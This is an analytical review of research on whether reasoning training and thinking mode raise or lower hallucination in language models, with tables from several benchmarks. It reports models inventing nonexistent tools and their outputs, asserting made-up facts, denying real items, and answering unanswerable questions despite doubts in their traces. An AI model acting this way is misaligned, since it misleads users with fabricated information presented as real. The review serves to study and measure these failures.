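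Model size also matters. The three largest losses on TriviaQA, between 16 and 30 points, were all in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no larger model lost more than 6 points. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-4-Z1-9B improved. A proper test would take one base model through all three routes with the same data, which Yao and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do. Findings on the full route also conflict. According to Hu and colleagues, Li and Ng (2025) found that RL often increases hallucination even after SFT.

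### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3's answers to each question with thinking off and on to check whether it still got the same questions right, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Each question falls into one of four groups: wrong both times, right both times, right only with thinking on, or right only with thinking off.

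Accuracy with thinking is the share right both times plus the share repaired. Accuracy without thinking is the share right both times plus the share spoiled. Subtracting one from the other gives

net change in accuracy = share repaired − share spoiled

On TriviaQA, thinking changed 11.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. Its overall accuracy therefore rose by 4.24 points, from 52.18% to 56.42%.

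The table adds other model sizes and tests. NQ-Open and PopQA are also sets of factual questions, while GSM8K contains math word problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Test and model | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change (points) | Spoiled, out of answers right without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | +6.94 | 22% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | +4.24 | 14% |
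| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 | 10% |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B | 9.42% | 8.12% | +1.30 | 21% |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-32B | 9.61% | 7.62% | +1.99 | 16% |
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 4.09% | 4.10% | −0.01 | 27% |
| PopQA, Qwen3-8B | 7.07% | 4.56% | +2.51 | 21% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 5.99% | 0.88% | +5.11 | 1% |

Thinking can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In 10,000 questions like those in NQ-Open, thinking would fix 942 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and make 812 of its right answers wrong, a net gain of only 130. Those 812 are about a fifth of the answers it gets right without thinking. On PopQA, the smallest model gains and loses almost the same number of right answers, so its accuracy hardly changes. In mathematics, by contrast, thinking makes only 1% of Qwen3-8B's right answers wrong.

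In one case, the model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues call this thinking-induced hallucination, but not every spoiled answer is a hallucination. They count abstentions as incorrect, so a change from a correct answer to "I don't know" also counts as spoiled. A change from a false answer to "I don't know" would be an improvement in honesty, but they score both as incorrect.

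Chance must account for some of the spoiled answers as well, because the models choose their words partly at random. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right in either mode, that question will end up in the spoiled group a quarter of the time even if thinking makes no difference. (It is equally likely to end up in the repaired group, so the net change is not biased.)

However, the mode does matter for some questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 76,523 trivia questions, six times in each mode, to build a training set for reducing the spoiling. They kept a question if the model got it right every time with thinking and never without, or if it got at least five more answers right without thinking than with it. In all, 5,660 questions passed. If the mode made no difference, at most about 260 should have passed by chance. The total includes questions where thinking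 helped as well as those where it hurt, so it doesn't show how many of the spoiled answers thinking caused.

These results also make Yao and colleagues' grouping less clear-cut. They place Qwen3-14B among the distilled models that lost accuracy, because its average was 0.4 points below its base model's. But when Wang, Zheng and colleagues switched thinking on in the same model, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 59.1% to 62.8%. That 3.7-point gain is close to the 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which Yao and colleagues place among the models that gained accuracy. Thinking also improved the results of the smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on all six factual tests that Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran.

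So at least part of the contrast between training routes comes from the choice of baseline. A distilled model can benefit from writing a reasoning trace even if it lost some knowledge when it was trained to write one. Qwen3-14B may be an example, since its accuracy on SimpleQA is still well below its base model's.

### Why a trace can help with a fact

Thinking can help even with questions that require no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. They asked each model the same question up to 100 times and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of answers was correct. Thinking raised this chance for every model on both tests, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

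This measures whether a model can reach a fact at all, not how reliably it does so. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt will be right at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time, but a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 95% of the time. Thinking also improved accuracy on single answers, though often by less.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Compared with thinking off, this meaningless trace still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second test. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in thinking mode doesn't explain the whole benefit. The model seems to use the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't show. On the SimpleQA subset, performance declined when the filler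 exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Real traces helped more than filler because they bring up related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off, it recovered most of the benefit. But the model generates these facts itself and can get them wrong. Traces containing a false one were substantially more likely to end in a false answer.

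*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored but can't produce directly. If so, thinking should do little for facts the model never learned.

### When the model lacks the answer

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this case with 300 questions about Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the models had access only to older wiki pages, which don't mention the item. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points.

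Thirteen of the models could answer with thinking on or off. With no wiki pages to consult, thinking made 8 of the 13 significantly less likely to admit that they lacked the answer, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none significantly more likely to. Instead of admitting this, the models most often denied that the item or feature existed. When the models could consult the older pages, the effect of thinking varied by model.

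Thakur and colleagues report that the result changes if these denials are counted as abstentions instead of failures. Counting them as failures seems right for measuring hallucination, because copper horse armour does exist and a player who believes the model will be misinformed. Still, the prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would prevent the denials.

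*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction, comparing Qwen models with thinking on and off on two sets of medical questions. Thinking made the models slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain when they had that option. A few extra correct answers may justify this change in a model that already rarely abstains. The change is harder to justify in medicine, because a doctor can look up a missing answer more easily than notice a false one.

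### HalluWorld

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides switch comparisons on more recent commercial models. Its questions are about small worlds whose complete state is available to a program, which can therefore mark every answer automatically. The worlds are rooms on a grid with doors, fire and floods; chess positions; and records of commands on a Linux computer. The paper counts any answer that is false in the given world as a hallucination. This definition is broader than false statements from memory, because it includes misreading a board or miscalculating what will happen next.

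Perceptual questions are about something directly in view. Memory questions require keeping track of changes over time, and causal questions are about what an action would lead to. Uncertainty questions require the model to recognize when it can't determine the answer. Compound questions combine several sources of information. The table gives hallucination rates with thinking off, then with thinking at medium effort.

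| World and question type | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perceptual | 3.7% → 1.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% | 0.3% → 0.4% |
| Grid, memory | 3.8% → 3.8% | 5.0% → 6.2% | 5.2% → 5.9% |
| Grid, causal | 20.1% → 25.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 24.5% → 25.3% |
| Grid, uncertainty | 3.4% → 3.4% | 1.1% → 1.1% | 0.8% → 0.1% |
| Grid, compound | 4.6% → 4.7% | 7.6% → 7.5% | 2.5% → 2.7% |
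| Chess, perceptual | 28.0% → 22.7% | 33.3% → 10.7% | 47.3% → 0.0% |
| Chess, memory | 29.2% → 2.1% | 31.3% → 8.3% | 85.4% → 0.0% |
| Chess, causal | 50.0% → 48.0% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% |
| Chess, compound | 20.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 10.0% | 26.0% → 0.0% |
| Linux, perceptual | not compared | 25.7% → 18.1% | 18.1% → 1.0% |
| Linux, memory | not compared | 12.0% → 11.1% | 15.7% → 2.8% |
| Linux, causal | not compared | 10.4% → 9.4% | 6.6% → 0.9% |
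| Linux, uncertainty | not compared | 41.3% → 36.5% | 19.2% → 23.1% |
| Linux, compound | not compared | 15.1% → 14.2% | 8.5% → 1.9% |

In chess, thinking lowered the hallucination rate for all three models on every type of question. On perceptual questions, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 47.3%, which is close to guessing because most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, to zero. GPT-5.4-mini improved much more on some questions than others. Its rate fell from 49.3% to 7.3% on perceptual questions, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% on memory questions, which require counting captures over a long series of moves without seeing the board.

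In the grid, both Claude models made fewer perceptual errors with thinking, but their causal error rates rose by 4 to 5 points and their overall rates by half a point. Sonnet 4.6's causal rate reached 27.1% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting several steps ahead gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events.

That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the hardest causal levels should then show the largest increases. On the six causal levels classed as hard, thinking slightly lowered the average rate for both Claude models. In one of these, a flood puts out a fire while a notice board gives false timings, and thinking cut Sonnet 4.6's rate from 56.1% to 38.5%. Most of the overall increase therefore probably comes from the three easier levels, where the models had less to gain from thinking.

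The size of the gains in chess and on Linux also depends on the test's token limits. By default, Liu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking, so a model with thinking off had almost no room to write out its working. They therefore treat the gap between thinking and standard models on Linux as an upper bound on the difference in ability. The limit makes the causal errors on the grid more surprising, because the thinking versions did worse there despite having far more room.

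With thinking on, both models did worst on the Linux questions they should have declined to answer. GPT-5.5's rate on these rose from 19.2% without thinking to 23.1% at medium effort, while its other four rates fell sharply. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention, but the increase is only about four questions out of 104, and at high effort the rate fell to 15.7%. Sonnet 4.6 improved at every level of effort. The Minecraft results are much stronger evidence that thinking can make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer.

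## On which tasks do reasoning models invent more?

Most of the tasks on which reasoning models have done worse than comparable models cannot be completed as given. For example, a math problem may lack a necessary number, a question may concern a disease that doesn't exist, or a request may require a tool the model doesn't have. The model should stop and tell the user why it can't complete the task. Several studies have found that reasoning models go ahead anyway more often than other models, but only some of those studies compared matched pairs of models.

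### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise or depend on opinion, and others leave out a necessary detail. In the paper's introductory example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model abstains if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, and its score is the share of these questions on which it abstains.

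The study compares two matched pairs: Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, with its R1 distillation, and Qwen2.5 32B with s1.1, a reasoning model that started from it. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less.

Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of three math and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. On these and a fourth set of math problems, the reasoning models again abstained less than the chat models, even though their training had focused on these subjects. However, s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5 on the answerable questions, so the same training that reduced wrong answers there also made failures to abstain more common.

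When s1.1's reasoning was cut off at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, but it abstained no more often on one set of math problems and less often on another. DeepSeek's distilled Llama showed the same trend, while the results for o1 were mixed.

The traces often contained doubts that the answers left out, which suggests that the models sometimes notice the problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. However, doubt in a trace is weak evidence that the model noticed a problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, they also got more false alarms on answerable questions, especially from s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its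 own work.

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified responses as abstentions or not. It was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample, but the responses in that sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Errors that affected both models in a pair equally would shrink the gap between them, so classification errors could explain the gap only if Llama 3.1 8B missed abstentions by reasoning models in particular.

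DeepSeek's distilled Llama had no RL of its own. To see what RL does, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers, then got worse after RL on math and on instructions that a program can check. Tülu 3 is a chat model that writes no separate reasoning trace, so deliberation can't have caused the decline.

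*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested RL more directly by comparing four small open models before and after RL training on about 40,000 competition math problems. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and could reply "I don't know". The three tests consisted of 600 math word problems with no solution, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that o3-mini had altered to make them unsolvable.

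In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem also said that the list starts at 1, so it must end at 69 and the erased number must be 7. Without that detail, the list could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

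On all three tests, all four models declined less often after RL. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or less. Training on math alone also reduced how often the models declined factual questions, to between 1% and 16%.

Even before RL, these models declined to answer at most about a fifth of the questions, averaged over the three tests, so the training removed an ability that was already weak. The scoring was also strict. A model that explained what was missing but put anything other than "I don't know" in the answer box would have failed.

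### Things that do not exist

A newly made-up term has no meaning, origin or date, so any such detail a model provides is a hallucination. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of other names became "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Then they asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated.

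The table shows hallucination rates for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms. The rate is the share of responses in which the model didn't abstain. For the two models that Jung and Gonen classify as reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and the R1 distillation, the rate covers only responses that reached a final answer.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
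| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS and the R1 distillation rarely claimed that a made-up term existed. But when the question assumed that the term existed, they usually answered as if it did. At low effort, GPT-OSS affirmed that 4% of the terms existed but gave a place of origin for 73%.

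Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but they tested no matched pairs. The R1 distillation was built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while the only Qwen2.5 model they tested has 7 billion. Size may explain part of the gap between those two, because in the newer Qwen3 family the 32B model invented considerably more than the 14B one. Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did worse than every other model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before it answers, yet it invented less than the two reasoning models on nearly every type of question.

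More reasoning didn't steadily increase invention either. GPT-OSS invented less often at medium effort than at low effort on all four questions about terms, and on the same four questions about invented events, places and creative works. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite for s1.1 on math problems. However, at medium effort GPT-OSS often reached its token limit before answering, and the rates exclude those runs. If those runs were more likely to end in an invention, excluding them would make medium effort look better than it was.

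Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which various models abstained and found that 11 still contained false information, for instance about a related concept. The hallucination rates in the table therefore understate how often the models stated something false.

The results for invented terms probably also apply to obscure terms that do exist. Abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real names (0.76) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.32). Jung and Gonen didn't include GPT-OSS or the R1 distillation in this comparison, so the correlation is less certain for those models.

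### Missing and unsuitable tools

A model working as an agent depends on tools, such as a program that looks up the weather or searches a company's files. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha et al., 2025) defines tool hallucination as inventing a tool that doesn't exist or using an available tool that is irrelevant to the task. For example, a model with no clock might respond to a request for the current time in a village by making up a function called get_current_time and then making up its output. The user receives a precise time that seems to come from a real source.

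Yin and colleagues wrote two sets of 296 requests. Each request required one particular tool. In the first set, the request named the tool, but the model had no tools. In the second, the model had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator when it needed a weather service. The model could not fulfill any of these requests, so the correct response was always that the necessary tool was missing. The table gives the share of responses that another model marked as hallucinations.

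| Model | Comparison | No tools | Unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | chat model → tool RL, no trace | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | chat model → tool RL, with trace | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | chat model → R1 distillation | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | chat model → R1 distillation | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
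| Qwen3-32B | thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Hallucination increased most with RL on tasks that required tools, where the model wrote a reasoning trace before each action. By the end of training, the model hallucinated on every request in the second set. It also got better at using real tools, with its score on a separate test rising from 13.6 to 23.5. Its instruction-following score fell by only one to three points, too little to explain the hallucinations.

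To check whether the model had simply learned to call tools in every situation, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model with RL on GSM8K's math word problems, which involve no tools. Tool hallucination still rose as training went on.

They then repeated the tool training without the reasoning trace, keeping the data, reward and other settings the same. Hallucination rose by only 7 to 9 points, so they conclude that the increase is linked more to reasoning itself than to RL in general. That is plausible, but the model trained without a trace also learned much less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the model with a trace reached 0.45. The model with a trace may hallucinate more because RL changed it more, not because it writes a trace. Comparing the two models at equal scores would help separate these explanations.

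The distilled models are weaker evidence because they aren't properly matched to their baselines. DeepSeek made the 7B one from a Qwen model specialized in math, not from the chat model used here as the baseline. Some of the difference could therefore come from the chat model's other training.

Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison and the smallest effects. All four rates were higher with thinking on, but with 296 requests per test, only the increase from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly too large to be chance. The increase from 4.1% to 5.4%, for instance, is four responses. Reasoning training seems to matter more here than switching thinking on in a model that already has that training, although the two kinds of comparison used different models.

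The requests in the first set told the model to use a specific tool, so some of the invented calls may come from following the instruction too literally. These requests resemble Jung and Gonen's questions about where a nonexistent thing originated, because in both, the user assumes that the thing exists.

### Meaningless questions

BullshitBench has 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense. In one, a company has switched from tabs to spaces in its code and wants to know how this will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Its creator, Peter Gostev, works at Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models. Three models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem or acceptance of the nonsense.

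According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on about 45% of the nonsense questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more thinking, on about 35%. Gostev interprets this as a sign that reasoning models often use the extra thinking to rationalize the nonsense. But the difference is only about ten questions, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance roughly one time in seven, or somewhat less often because both got the same questions.

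Arena tested more than 80 models, many of them at several reasoning levels, and reports that extended reasoning made results worse for most model families other than Anthropic's. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique with no institutional backing, reanalyzed the published data and found a more even split. Among 25 models tested at different reasoning levels, more reasoning helped 8, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. Most of the models it helped were from Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI, and most of those it hurt were from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot.

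Orbis argues that the harm comes partly from the scoring. The graders check whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. Reasoning made responses slightly shorter on average for Anthropic's Claude models and longer for other models. About 6% of the responses graded as accepting nonsense explicitly identified the problem. For example, a response from Gemini 2.0 Flash stated that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and devised a way to score it.

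This objection matters less for hallucination than for testing whether models can spot nonsense. Someone who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity has been given something invented, even if the first sentence contains a caveat. Orbis also cites a question that Gemini 3 Pro dismissed with reasoning off, but called "magnificent" and constructed an answer to with reasoning on. Orbis thinks the second response shows deeper understanding, but a user would have been better off with the first.

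More seriously, all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a model with good judgment. The grading is also rough. The three graders agree about 80% of the time by Arena's count, and Orbis puts their reliability just below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions.

### Images

Some reasoning models write a trace about a picture before describing it or answering questions about it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point in the trace where false details first appear. Its main test model was R1-Onevision-7B, a small open model, which was asked to describe images in detail. GPT-5 divided each trace into ordinary steps and loosely associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to what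 it might expect. Three people checked the labels.

The associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of the ordinary ones. Traces with more false details led to answers with more false details, with a correlation above 0.96. While writing the answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image, compared with the trace. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the input affects the next token.) The model was relying mostly on the trace by then, so an object it had invented there could easily end up in the description.

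This compares steps in the same traces, so it doesn't show that reasoning models hallucinate more about images than other models do. The factor of five may also be too high. A step could be labeled associative because it mentions an object missing from the picture, and then the label would partly depend on the hallucination it is supposed to predict.

### When the right response is to stop

The image results only partly resemble the others, because the model can do the task and goes wrong by continuing past what it can see. With the missing number, the made-up term, the absent tool and the meaningless question, it should not have started to answer. In each case a reasoning model can produce something that looks like a solution by supplying what is missing, such as 18 integers, a place of origin or the output of a clock. A longer trace gives it more room both to invent such a detail and to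 detect that the detail has no basis.

Trouble stopping doesn't explain every error, since thinking also made Claude models slightly worse at predicting what would happen next in HalluWorld's grid rooms, where the questions had definite answers. Not every reasoning model has trouble stopping, either. On BullshitBench, Arena reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly pushed back on 91% of questions and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 78%. Even among OpenAI's models, the reasoning model o3 did so on 26%, more than twice GPT-4o's 12%, and GPT-5.4 did so on 48%.

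The matched pairs all involve open models, most of them small and none newer than Qwen3 (2025). Developers of the largest models of late 2026 don't release versions from before reasoning training, so it is unknown whether reasoning still has the same drawback in those models. On BullshitBench, reasoning models from the same year can differ far more from one another than they do between reasoning levels. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 is about 46 points, more than four times the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

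## Why does reasoning training change hallucination, and can training repair it?

The best-supported explanation is that reasoning training usually gives a model no reward for saying "I don't know", so the model learns to guess. This would explain why reasoning models often answer questions that have no answer. It doesn't explain why a model can get a question wrong with thinking on when it gets the same question right with thinking off. Researchers have proposed other causes for that, mostly on weaker evidence.

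Hallucination starts before reasoning training. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. For arbitrary facts, the minimum rate depends on the share that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data, and a model can't work out a missing birthday from the others. The minimum no longer applies after further training, which can teach the model to abstain but can also teach it to guess.

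### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, since even a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10 and may still rate an abstention below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

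Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points. Its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when p − (1 − p)k is positive, which means p / (1 − p) must be greater than k. To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

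k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts one point per wrong answer, so it favours answering at any confidence above 50%.

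Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to RL. DeepSeek's method, for example, scores 16 attempts at each question and compares each score with the average. Suppose a model abstains in 8 attempts and guesses in the other 8, getting 2 right and 6 wrong. The table gives each attempt's adjusted score, which determines whether training makes that response more or less likely.

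| Attempt | No penalty for wrong answers | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | +2.65 | +1.26 |
| Abstained (8) | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Wrong (6) | −0.38 | −1.26 |

Without a penalty, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. With the penalty, it encourages them.

The experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which models almost stopped saying "I don't know" after ordinary RL on math problems, fits this account well. So does Tülu 3, which abstained less after RL even though it writes no separate trace. But the argument applies to every language model, and developers of chat models want high benchmark scores too. It predicts a difference between reasoning models and chat models only if reasoning training relies more on such rewards. Distilled models had no RL, although they may have learned to guess from the traces they imitated. Scoring also can't explain why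 a single trained model loses a correct answer when it thinks, because its thinking and non-thinking modes come from the same training.

### Rewards that ignore the steps

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, attribute increased hallucination to rewards that depend only on the final answer. They compared six reasoning models with chat models and report that all six hallucinated more. The table shows the share of truthful or correct responses for the comparisons where they give exact scores. They tested both GPT-4o and o1 but did not treat them as a pair.

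| Comparison | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1 distillation | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B → R1 distillation | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

OpenAI's reasoning model did better than its chat model on all three tests, so the decline isn't universal. The R1 result also conflicts with that of Yao and colleagues, who found R1 more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The tests differ, so both results may be right. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a grader model judges whether a response is truthful, whereas Yao and colleagues counted correct answers. If abstentions count as truthful, R1 could lose points by guessing more often and still give more correct answers.

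The very low scores look suspicious. In HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct one of two answers to a question, so random guessing should score about 50%. The distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%. Many of its responses probably contained no usable choice and counted as errors, which would be a serious fault but not hallucination. It is hard to believe that the model could recognize the right answer and then choose the wrong one almost every time.

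Li and Ng also read 200 responses from HaluEval in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. The sample left out every question where R1's reasoning corrected a V3 mistake, so it doesn't show that the steps do more harm than good.

Li and Ng's theoretical argument starts with a model that answers correctly with probability p and gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. When p is small, most attempts earn nothing and the model learns nothing from them, while an occasional success causes a large jump. They say that the variance of the training signal is then extremely high, but by their own formula it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is small. The fluctuation relative to the average signal, √((1 − p)/p), does grow as p shrinks. It is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so learning from rare successes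 is still erratic.

They also argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and that this randomness leads to hallucinations. However, their proof assumes a minimum amount of variety instead of deriving it from the training. They are also right that a model which always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it towards a different one. In DeepSeek's method, if all 16 attempts are equally wrong, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change. But this only explains why RL would fail to remove a falsehood, not why it would add new ones.

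A simpler objection to rewarding only the final answer is that it can reinforce false statements. Ordinary RL gives every token in an attempt the same adjusted score, so if a trace contains a false statement but the answer is right, training makes the false statement more likely too. This probably matters more for factual questions, where a model can get a date wrong in passing and still name the right person, than in mathematics, where a false step usually spoils the result. It can't directly explain the largest declines in the table, though, because those are in distilled models that had no RL.

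### Repetition, contradiction and reflection

A trace can also go wrong in ways that have no equivalent in a chat model. Yao and colleagues looked for two of these in the traces behind wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same faulty idea. In think-answer mismatch, its answer doesn't follow from its trace. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to label the traces with these faults.

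| Model and training route | Repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B, SFT then RL | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero, RL alone | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

Both faults were more common after RL alone than after the full route, and repetition was also more common after distillation. But each route has only one model, and DeepMath-Zero is much smaller than the GLM model. (The paper calls the distilled model 7B in one place and 32B in another.) More importantly, over three quarters of the wrong answers from every model had neither fault, so the main cause must be something else.

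Repetition doesn't always lead to a hallucination in the answer, either. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation in its trace until it ran out of space, and never answered. A distilled model showed mismatch when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but answered Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so an answer that matched the trace would also have been false.

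In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model rechecks its own claims. They wrote questions about the published specifications for internet protocols, so they could check every claim against a fixed body of text. Some questions were based on correct facts, while others contained about three planted errors each.

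On questions based on correct facts, traces that led to hallucinations averaged 53 claims and 9.3 explicit reflections, such as returning to an earlier claim to check it. Traces that led to correct answers averaged 37 claims and 4.4 reflections. The hallucinating traces also had about 50% more reflection per claim and used phrases like "but wait" more than twice as often. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection strengthens false beliefs, because the model often became more confident in a claim after rechecking it without finding new support.

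The individual traces they describe do show this happening, but the averages are weaker evidence, because difficult questions would make a model hesitate more and fail more even if the hesitation did no harm. On questions with planted errors, the traces in which the model rejected the errors were slightly longer (1,254 tokens) than those in which it hallucinated (1,173 tokens).

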